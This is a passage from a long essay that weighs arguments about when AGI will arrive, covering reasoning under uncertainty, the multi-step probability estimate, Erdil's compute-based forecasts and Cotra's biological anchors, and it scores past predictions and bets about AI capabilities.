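This second criticism identifies a real mistake. Every lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but it doesn't follow that nobody will win. Similarly, each detailed story about how AI kills everyone may be improbable while the chance that one of them comes true is high. Any particular account of how someone builds AGI by 2030 is also probably wrong, but we can infer little from that about the chance that someone builds it by then.

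The philosopher Justin Weinberg raised a further problem in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*. Cowen's claim that AI was very likely to upset most existing arrangements is itself a bold prediction. Someone who can make it is not completely agnostic, and has to explain why their agnosticism begins where it does.

Still, Alexander was not entirely fair to Cowen, who never argued that everything would be fine because nobody could predict the outcome. Cowen expected many bad disruptions, and he had paid for some research on making AI safe. He also argued for going ahead on the grounds that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway. Nobody could choose to keep the world as it was, and AI at least offered large benefits in return for the upheaval. Alexander's long quotations from the essay leave this argument out. Cowen may be wrong, but he doesn't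 commit the fallacy here, because he compares the risks of building AI with the risks of not building it.

Two months later, in an interview he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen argued that the worriers needed to make a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. This places a burden of proof on people who want the government to act. Similarly, a criminal court acquits a defendant who is probably guilty if the evidence falls short of the high standard required to send someone to prison. The acquittal doesn't make the defendant any less likely to have committed the crime. Cowen can consistently ask for strong evidence before the state restricts AI, but that rule gives him no reason to think the danger is small or that AGI is far away.

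Alexander's rule for total uncertainty also gives absurd results when we apply it to dates. He wrote that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a 50% probability. Someone who knows nothing about AGI would then give 50% to both "AGI will arrive within one year" and "AGI will arrive within 20 years", which leaves no chance that it arrives between one and 20 years from now. He meant the rule to show that anyone with a different number needs a specific case for it, but when the question is about timelines, people who say 50% need one too.

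### From "we have no idea" to "very soon"

Some people make the opposite inference, that because nobody has a good estimate of when AGI will arrive, there must be a significant chance of it in the next two to five years. Our ignorance is a reason not to give those years almost no probability, but it doesn't tell us how much to give them. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the next 1,000 years gives AGI a 0.5% chance within five years. Someone who spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a wait of one to ten years is as likely as one of ten to 100 or 100 to 1,000, gives it 23%. The second person also gives a 33% chance to a wait of more than a century, which people who make this argument rarely mention.

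Ord reaches a similar figure with a better argument. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance within five years. He argues that to be sure AI will transform the world soon, or sure that it won't, you would have to think it very unlikely that some of the equally informed people who disagree with you see things more clearly than you do. He adds that many of them have broad timelines themselves. He also notes that since 2023 the forecasts of Kokotajlo, who expects AGI early, and Erdil, who expects it later, have moved toward each other.

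Ord gets his near-term probability from people who have studied the question and take near dates seriously, so his argument depends on how those people are chosen. Anyone who spends years forecasting AGI probably already found the idea plausible, and his sample doesn't include the computational physicists who laughed at the question in 2025. His argument is stronger when he warns government ministers that uncertainty doesn't entitle them to pick the credible date they like best. That warning applies equally to people who want AGI soon.

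### Why people talk past each other about probabilities

Cowen never gave a probability of extinction, and Alexander complained about it. Some people refuse on principle to give one. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can calculate the odds, as with dice, from true uncertainty, where we can't. *Knightian Uncertainty*, a paper from Harvard Law School, suggests that AI may be a case of the second, in which people can imagine the outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. People facing this kind of uncertainty are often tempted to choose whatever avoids the worst outcome, so refusing to give a number doesn't automatically support a relaxed attitude.

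Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, drew a slightly different distinction in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Some people report the probability they get from their own model of the world, while others first adjust it for flaws or gaps the model may have that they can't identify. Both groups give numbers, unlike strict followers of Knight. In Ngo's example, someone who can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because nobody understands the subject well.

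He favoured the adjustment for several reasons. A question about the far future may be ambiguous. It may not make sense, like asking how heavy phlogiston is (the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off). Or the true answer may be something nobody can yet imagine. Someone in 1823 guessing the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have considered every science they could think of and still missed computer science.

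Suppose two people share a model that gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within three years. The first reports 90%. The second trusts the model only 60% and thinks the chance is 15% if the model is wrong, so they report 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15%, or 60%. The second assumes the first person's 90% already allows for unknown flaws in the model, and replies that nobody can predict the future that well. The first thinks the second is ignoring the evidence. Ngo found that this kept happening in his debates with Yudkowsky about the danger from AI, and that they argued about how to reason when they could have been comparing the grounds for their views.

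The adjustment also affects confident long timelines. If the shared model had given AGI a 1% chance, the second person would have reported about 7%. So people who object that nobody can predict the future well enough to be 90% sure AGI is coming soon should also object when someone is 99% sure it isn't. How far the adjustment moves a forecast, and in which direction, depends on the 15% the second person falls back on, and they need a reason for that figure too.

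*AGI Isn't Close*, an essay-prize entry, makes this mistake openly. It argues that probabilities are not useful for questions about the nature of reality, but also that AGI will be much harder to achieve than people may believe. A person can decline to give a probability, but saying that AGI isn't close is still making a forecast.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher on AI risk, has a more practical reason for disliking these numbers. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he explains that a single probability combines things he has a model of with things he doesn't, such as how many people will be doing original research on AGI in 15 years. A listener can't tell which part they disagree with. It would help to follow Ngo's advice, which is to describe the model first ("I see very few ways this could take more than ten years") and then state whether any number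 includes an allowance for unknown flaws.

Ngo also noticed that assumptions about the burden of proof can affect people's probability estimates. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, a 40% chance that it won't, and a 40% chance that they are missing something too important to say either way. If each has to give a single probability that it will arrive, the one who thinks the burden lies with people who say "soon" counts the uncertain 40% as "no" and reports 20%. The one who thinks it lies with people who say "far" counts it as "yes" and reports 60%.

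## What arguments have been given for a distant date?

Someone who is confident that AGI is far away needs a reason beyond the fact that nobody knows how to build it. Some argue that too many uncertain steps remain, or that AGI needs several deep ideas that can only come one after another. Others argue that new approaches take decades to mature, or that computing power and data grow too slowly. The people making these arguments differ on what counts as AGI, and some of them are not very confident that it is far away.

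### Multiplying ten steps

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest that asked, among other things, how likely AGI was by 2043. The judges' estimates ran from about 10% to about 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, entered with an estimate of 0.4%. Their essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), lists ten things that all have to happen. They estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones happen, then multiply the ten probabilities.

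| Step | Chance by 2043 | Running product | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | not needed |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
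| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | 98% |

Even with no risk of derailment by events such as war, pandemics or regulation, the five technical steps bring the total probability down to about 1%. Including the 38% chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment lowers it to 0.4%.

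"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" defines transformative AGI as systems that already do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. A machine as intelligent as a person wouldn't count if it cost too much to run, even if it wrote books and scientific papers. Of the steps the paper considers, inventing the algorithms is the closest to finding a missing idea. The paper gives that step a 60% chance of happening by 2043, while admitting that no one knows how to do it. Its overall estimate of 0.4% is therefore not evidence that the idea itself is decades away.

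Their two lowest entries reduce the overall estimate the most. The 40% for fast learning reflects how slow practice can be outside a simulation. The game-playing program AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, because a computer can simulate and score a board game very quickly. A self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, and Waymo had been working on the problem for 14 years. If AGI appeared in 2038 and had to learn most jobs that way, it might not finish by 2043.

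The 16% for cost depends on an estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second. By that measure, computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. AGI would then be affordable only if it needed far less computation than a brain.

Suppose a reader accepts everything else but raises fast learning from 40% to 90% and affordable cost from 16% to 80%. The total rises about 11-fold, from 0.4% to 4.5%, which is still below the judges' range. The original total is about what ten entries of 58% each would give. A total of 10% would require entries of about 79% each, and a total of 50% would require about 93% each.

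This makes the method look like a trick, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss whether it is. They bring up the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump survived all six. A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so 50% was too low for the sixth. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

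Multiplying the separate probabilities of each step can greatly understate the chance that all of them succeed. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one, and that each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it's easy and a 26% chance if it's hard. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 58% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%. But the chance that all ten succeed is about 17%, because the problem has a 50% chance of being easy, and if it is, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or 35%. A careful forecaster would raise the estimate after each success, from 58% for the first step to 76% for the second and 85% for the third.

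Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this. For instance, they assume that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than ours does. If they allowed for it fully, the multiplication is correct. But to do that, they have to imagine a world in which four unlikely things have already happened, then judge how likely the fifth is without going back to thinking about the present. This is hard to do and even harder for a reader to check.

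Their list may also leave out routes to AGI where progress on one step makes up for a shortfall in another. Very efficient algorithms would need fewer chips, and a very capable AI could manage with clumsier robots. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 1 in 32. The right answer is 1 in 2, because a high value for one can offset a low value for another.

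Sanders replied to Christiano that their probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that they had considered a wide range of possible chip needs. Elsewhere, though, Sanders conceded that they had given no explicit weight to some scenarios a reader had raised, and that including them would lead to "much higher numbers". He also accepted that they might have overestimated the chance that a war over Taiwan would derail AGI, by relying too much on the current locations of chip factories.

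The method used in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" doesn't always produce a tiny number, since it gives 41% for 2100. The paper makes a reasonable case that AGI won't be doing nearly all the world's work cheaply by 2043, because factories and robots take time to build. Its figure of 0.4% is much less secure, and even if it is right, AGI that is expensive or has no body would still be quite possible by then.

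### Several deep ideas, one after another

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that AGI will come from combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent (training a network through many small corrections). He believes, though not with great confidence, that we still lack some of the ideas AGI needs. He expects the missing ideas to come from unusually good thinkers, who often have to find one idea before they can reach the next.

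If the ideas come in sequence, each depending on the last, money helps less than we might expect, because hiring more people does little to speed up the sequence. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, had argued that the computing power used for AI was growing about four times as fast as it had for most of the field's history. He concluded that the field was passing through the possible requirements for AGI unusually quickly, so the chance of success each year was unusually high. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument works only if all the necessary inputs are growing. In his view, deep thinking about intelligence was growing much more slowly, because many new researchers were enlarging or adjusting existing methods.

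Benson-Tilsen also criticises the intuition, common among people who expect AGI soon, that it could arrive at any time because researchers have removed the obvious obstacles AI used to face. He answers that bridges stand because engineers design them to carry weight, and that seeing no obstacle to building a bridge doesn't give anyone a design for one.

He makes a similar point about people who say that AI "just needs" memory, self-play, or the ability to keep learning. Each term covers a broad category, and the version researchers have may be much weaker than what AGI needs. For example, AlphaZero learned by playing against copies of itself, but children learn through far richer kinds of play.

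He allows that some things succeed unless something stops them. Animal breeders got good results without understanding genetics, but they were selecting among genomes that evolution had already refined. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI researchers have no comparable material to select from. The text used to train language models could count as such material, since it contains an enormous amount of human thinking. He replies that the models gain mostly the concepts already in their data, and need far more examples than people do to gain them. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski, he holds that the real question about AGI is whether a system can come up with ideas of its own.

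The best reply to Benson-Tilsen is that evolution produced general intelligence without understanding anything, so understanding can't be necessary, and researchers who tinker with large networks might produce it too. He accepts that a big enough artificial evolution would eventually work. But he expects that setting one up would itself take new ideas, because shortcuts that save computing power could remove whatever made natural evolution so productive. The transformer gives the reply some support, since many of its abilities appeared only after other researchers made it much larger.

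In 2023 Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI within the next 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%. He gave another 40% to 45% to the 45 years or so after that, and his median was about 2075. He suggested that a proper model would start from Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to occur in sequence. The same model gave 8% for three missing ideas arriving on average once every ten years.

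His figures are easy to reproduce with it:

| Missing ideas | Average time for each | Median wait for AGI | Chance within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 30 years | 50 years | 9% |
| Three | 20 years | 53 years | 4% |

A person who believes that two or three deep ideas are missing, and that each takes a few decades, should roughly agree with Benson-Tilsen. But he wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI required, and that the rest might take only a couple of decades. He also set his near-term figure higher than his model implied in case the model was wrong, as Ngo recommends.

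His timeline is long, but he is not confident in it. Around the start of 2025 he wrote that he still believed essentially all of it, and he gave AGI a roughly 20% chance of arriving by 2045. He said he would change his mind if, for example, an AI came up on its own with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, or if one matched the language models of the time after training on 300 times less data. AI systems have since solved some hard problems posed by mathematicians, but his first criterion requires new concepts.

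### How long a new approach takes to mature

In October 2025 the writer Yarrow Bouchard defended a much more confident claim, that the chance of AGI by 2032 was well below 0.1%. Bouchard considered it less likely than Jill Stein, a minor-party candidate, winning the 2028 US presidential election. Bouchard's standard for AGI included learning from as few examples as a person needs, which is stricter than being able to do a person's job. One reader objected that AI could automate human work without learning so efficiently, because it is fast and cheap enough to compensate.

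Much of Bouchard's case is about language models. In one study of programmers, AI assistance made them 19% slower. In a different study, models did no better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when researchers gave them the method for solving it. Bouchard also expected further scaling to become harder, partly because developers might run out of human-written text around 2028. Bouchard concluded that AGI needs an approach nobody has found yet, and that even if somebody found it soon, it was extremely unlikely to lead to a working AGI within seven years.

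Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agreed that language models wouldn't become AGI but objected to the last step. In 2018, he pointed out, the approach behind large language models existed only in a paper or two. Within seven years, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, researchers had published 40,000 papers about it, and its systems could pass almost any written exam, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that somebody who heard this predicted in 2018 would have called it extremely unlikely.

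Bouchard replied that language models still weren't AGI after those seven years, so the example showed rapid progress without showing that a new approach could get all the way. That is a fair objection. Byrnes had also picked a single case, and one that is famous for its speed. The discussion produced several other intervals:

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First mathematical model of a neural network, 1943 | AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol, 2016 | 73 |
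| An early form of backpropagation, the standard way to train networks, 1970 | AlexNet, 2012 | 42 |
| AI researcher Yann LeCun's plan for human-level AI, 2022 | Human-level AI, by his own estimate | at least 12 |
| First GPT model, 2018 | Language models of 2025 | 7 |

These do not measure the time from the decisive idea to AGI, and they depend heavily on the chosen starting point. Byrnes pointed out that the right approach may already have been in obscure papers for ten years or more. The relevant period would then run from the last paper that nobody notices to a working AGI, and it could be much shorter than the whole history of the approach.

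Bouchard also cited Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning who gave a 25% chance that we would understand intelligence by 2030. Sutton may be too optimistic, as Bouchard believed, but his estimate is weak support for a probability below 0.1%.

Bouchard's limit of 0.1% requires near certainty. If there is a 10% chance that the right approach already exists or will appear very soon, and a 10% chance that it would then mature by 2032, AGI has a 1% chance of arriving by then, ten times the limit. Both chances would have to be about 3% to bring the result down to 0.1%. Language models would also have to be almost certain not to lead to AGI by 2032. Bouchard cited a survey in which about three quarters of AI experts doubted that scaling them would lead to AGI. But even if scaling had only a 5% chance of working, and a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2032 if it did work, the chance of AGI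 by 2032 would be at least 0.5%.

When Byrnes asked the reason for such confidence, Bouchard cited an intuition from watching AI progress and said nobody could rigorously estimate how long a new approach would take. Bouchard also cited Deutsch on why nobody can predict new science. But if nobody can foresee the missing idea, it is hard to be more than 99.9% sure that it won't arrive and mature by a given date. Byrnes wrote that he wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had only claimed that the chance of a new approach maturing in time was below 20%. They mostly disagreed about whether one could go from calling this "unlikely" to calling it "practically impossible", and Bouchard didn't give the argument needed to support the stronger claim.

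### Slow inputs and a long list of abilities

Ege Erdil, the more cautious forecaster in the November 2026 discussion, tried to replace intuitions of this kind with measurements. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he asked when AI would be able to do all the work people can do remotely. In April 2025, his median estimate was about 20 years away.

Erdil began by looking for a trend with a definite end point. He estimated that people around the world earn about 20 trillion dollars a year from work they could do remotely, and treated this as the revenue the AI industry would reach once it had automated all of that work. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 20 trillion dollars in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annual revenue had risen roughly linearly, by about 80 billion dollars each year, and at that pace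 it would take around 250 years. Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the next doubling takes one year:

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 15% | 12 years |
| 30% (Erdil's assumption) | 26 years |
| 50% (a straight line) | 127 years |

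Erdil wrote that his choice of 30% didn't matter much, because any allowance for a slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. But the choice does seem to matter, since a slowdown half as strong gives only 12 years in the table. The combined revenue of internet companies did give him a good precedent for a large slowdown. It doubled about every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

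Revenue is also an indirect measure of what AI can do. Businesses take time to adopt a new system, so AGI could exist for years before it earned 20 trillion dollars. And a single idea that made existing chips far more productive wouldn't show up in Nvidia's past sales.

Erdil therefore needed a reason to doubt that AI would suddenly speed up its own development. Many people with short timelines expect AI to become good at programming first and then rapidly improve its own software. He answered that research involves much more than programming, and that it also requires data and computers for experiments. Adding millions of artificial researchers wouldn't help much if they all had to wait for the same machines. He himself called these arguments "not very strong", and gave about a 10% chance that algorithms would start improving ten times faster within a decade without a large increase in computing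 power. Estimates of the effect still varied a year later, when *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) collected figures for how much AI sped up coding that ranged from 1.04 times to 4 times.

Erdil also expected AGI to need an enormous number of chips. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but he estimated that they are less than ten times faster at research tasks that take many steps. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle most with what people find easiest. One explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect skills such as moving around, but very little time to perfect arithmetic. Erdil inferred that AI would lose most of its advantage in speed and cost as it took on the remaining tasks.

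He therefore guessed that AI would overtake human work when all the world's AI chips performed more calculations than all the world's brains. He estimated that a brain performs 10^15 calculations a second. By that estimate, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about four million brains. In 20 years, spending 10 trillion dollars a year could buy ten times the computing power of all living people's brains.

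But nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. Erdil's figure is at least 100,000 times lower than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. If Erdil is right, the cost gap that made them so pessimistic had already closed by 2023. If they are right, the computers Erdil expects in 20 years would match at most a million brains. Bouchard mentioned a common estimate of 10^18, which lies between the two. All four think AGI is probably a long way off, but one of the main reasons given for this rests on figures that can't all be right.

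Erdil's remaining reason is that AI may still lack many human abilities. In the March 2025 podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, he debated this with Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, an AI-generated account that its poster had not checked against the recording, reports that Erdil described two puzzles devised by Colin Fraser. In one, a password is in one of 16 files, and if a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must therefore be in the last file, but language models opened files at random. In the other, the password is in one of ten files, opening a file costs a dollar, and finding the password earns three dollars. Finding it takes five or six attempts on average, so it is better not to play, but the models played anyway.

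AI systems that could solve advanced mathematics problems were failing at simple planning. Erdil concluded that practical competence was a separate and harder problem, and he expected more problems to appear once researchers solved it, as had happened before. Barnett thought perhaps only one or two major obstacles remained. Games, language and mathematics had each looked difficult until somebody applied enough computing power in the right way, and he expected the same of planning. Erdil replied that those successes had come during a decade in which the computing power used for AI grew about a billionfold, and that nobody could repeat that growth soon.

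It isn't obvious how to settle this, because nobody has a complete list of human abilities to test models against. Particular puzzles that current models fail are weak evidence of a lasting gap, since the next model may solve them. But the gap between tidy test problems and messy real work remained in August 2026, when *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* listed it among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

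Despite these reasons for expecting a long wait, Erdil gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. His median was 20 years, which made his timeline almost identical to Ben's. In 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for all work, several years earlier than his previous median for remote work alone.

### Which of these arguments supply a known path?

Erdil comes closest to describing a known path, because he names measurable inputs, estimates how fast they will grow and says roughly how much of them AGI will need. But that amount depends on an uncertain figure for the brain, and he doesn't know how many abilities are missing. His timeline is broad because he allows for both uncertainties.

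Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that after somebody invented AGI, companies would still have to build factories, power stations and robots. Engineers can estimate how long that takes, which supports some confidence that AGI won't be cheap and widespread immediately after the breakthrough. It does little to show when the breakthrough will come, and their explanation for the algorithms themselves begins with "Hard to say".

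Benson-Tilsen describes what he thinks is missing and says he can't tell how long it will take to find. Bouchard also describes what is missing, but adds a minimum time for a new approach to mature without showing where that minimum comes from. Of these authors, only Bouchard is nearly certain that AGI itself won't arrive within a few years, and Bouchard says less about the remaining steps than Erdil or Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do.

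## How have predictions of what AI could and could not do turned out?

Nobody has a complete path to AGI, so we rely heavily on forecasters' judgement. We can check that judgement against predictions about smaller achievements, many of which have already come true or failed. Each side tends to remember the other's mistakes, so it helps to judge everyone by the same standard.

Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Giving 2% to something that happens scores 0.96, as does giving 98% to something that doesn't. Most famous predictions about AI came without a probability, so often we can only check whether the predicted event happened by the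 stated date.

### Feats that arrived early

About a year before his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading researchers for predictions that could be proved wrong. Most of the panel had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI.

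One panellist named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Programs were getting 50% to 60% of these right, and guessing would get 50%. This panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% in two years.

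Both predictions came true. A program reached about 70% on Winograd schemas within months, but none had passed 80% when the two years ended in the autumn of 2018. By the end of 2019, however, a language model had reached 90%. The researchers who got this result suspected that such models relied partly on which words tend to occur together, so they wrote a harder set of problems. Their best model scored 79% on the new set, while people scored 94%.

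Emptying a dishwasher has remained difficult for robots for much longer. Companies have filmed humanoid robots doing it, but a film of a single success doesn't show how often the robot breaks plates. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) calls such demonstrations theatre in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He complains that the "homes" in them are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. A company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes.

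Both of the panel's predictions were therefore correct, a better record than Yudkowsky's account of the silence might suggest. But AI achieved one of the two feats only about a year after the deadline, and these were the feats the panel thought of when they had to name something they were sure about. Yudkowsky had also misjudged a feat. In a 2017 comment on Econlib, he wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, including one that AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol at Go.

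A much larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast the answers to 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects concerned and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

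| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Given the experts' forecasts, the results on the first three tests are only mildly surprising. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect one result in four to land in the top quarter of their probability distribution. The Olympiad forecasts are harder to excuse. Superforecasters gave the outcome a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%, which result in Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The four misses also aren't independent, because a group that underestimated language models in general would miss on all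 of them.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million tonnes. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

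### Two bets that went wrong quickly

The economist Bryan Caplan is known for winning bets, usually by expecting less change than others do. ChatGPT got a D on his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. He bet Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six latest exams by January 2029.

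Three months later, a reader gave the same exam to GPT-4. It scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had an independent 50% chance of an A, an AI would get at least five As on six exams only 11% of the time, so these expectations made him a strong favourite to win. After GPT-4's result, he gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck and refused to concede.

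When GPT-4 got an A on one of Caplan's exams, he first suspected that it had seen his answers, because he had posted them on his blog. Friends assured him that it had no new training data. He then reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it had also gotten an A on a newer exam from a different course.

One of Caplan's readers had objected from the start that someone who always predicts a new technology will disappoint may be right 95% of the time, but will miss every technology that changes the world. Caplan's base rate was a reasonable starting point, but he gave it too much weight against what language models could already be seen doing.

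Barnett had lost a similar bet after taking the opposite side. According to an online post in April 2022, there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In response, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet at even odds that AI would reach at most one of them by the start of 2026, or at three to one in their favour that it would reach at most one by 2030. One person accepted the 2026 bet and another accepted the 2030 bet.

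Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu that December. They would almost certainly have lost the 2026 bet anyway, since models passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Barnett went back over the milestones and explained what he had overlooked:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing already gets 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
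| A training run using hardware worth a billion dollars | The existing trend would get there in about three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on APPS, a programming test | Faulty programs could pass it |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold medal | Probably easier than he had heard |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes | Still thought they were right |
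| A Tesla that makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in their lives |

Barnett could have avoided most of these errors by reading the test questions and extending the trend lines, without foreseeing any new ideas. For example, the earlier record on MATH was only 6.9%, which made the test look hard, but the model that set it was a version of GPT-2, which was small and old even then.

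The bet was also a poor test of long timelines. At three to one, Barnett and Besiroglu risked 500 dollars to win 1,500, so they needed just over a 25% chance of winning to come out ahead on average. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet. Several readers also objected that someone could agree with the original post's 30% and still turn down an even bet.

### A careful model with one bad number

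In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built "biological anchors", the most influential model of AI timelines of its day. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone could afford it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviews how the model did.

Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. The most natural ones start from how much calculation a human brain does and allow for how long the AI must practise each kind of task. The largest adds up all the calculation done by animal nervous systems over the history of evolution. She weighted each guess and combined them.

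The other side of the comparison is effective compute, the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them. It grows when companies spend more, chips get cheaper or researchers find better algorithms. The model's median date, the year when effective compute has an even chance of being enough, was in the early 2050s.

Alexander reports that Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices, and so foresaw the enormous data centres that followed. But she expected better algorithms to raise efficiency by about 30% a year, and Epoch AI later measured a rise of about 200% a year. Her model and a later one by Davidson predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the predicted rate would produce a 600-fold increase and the actual rate a 140,000-fold one.

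If AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, getting there takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the model's forecast moved to 2030.

The 30% came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. Cotra assumed slower progress than they had found, because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities of a transformative AI. Progress turned out to be faster at the frontier, where researchers had more improvements left to find. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

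There is little evidence for some readers' suspicion that a date much earlier than 2050 would have looked too strange to publish, and that she would have adjusted something else to avoid it. Hernandez and Brown's measurement was almost the only suitable one available in 2020, and even without her adjustment, the rate it gave would have been far too slow.

Among critics at the time, Yudkowsky distrusted the whole method and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander judges that no such shift has happened, but that Yudkowsky was right that either the existing approach or a new one might succeed sooner. A blogger called Nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model could depend on one or two guesses, and mentioned the algorithms almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected in 2022 that Cotra should have entered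 key rates as ranges instead of single numbers. Ranges would have put more probability on early dates. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median of forecasts in 2026.

In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a further objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had judged how far AI algorithms fell short of the brain partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

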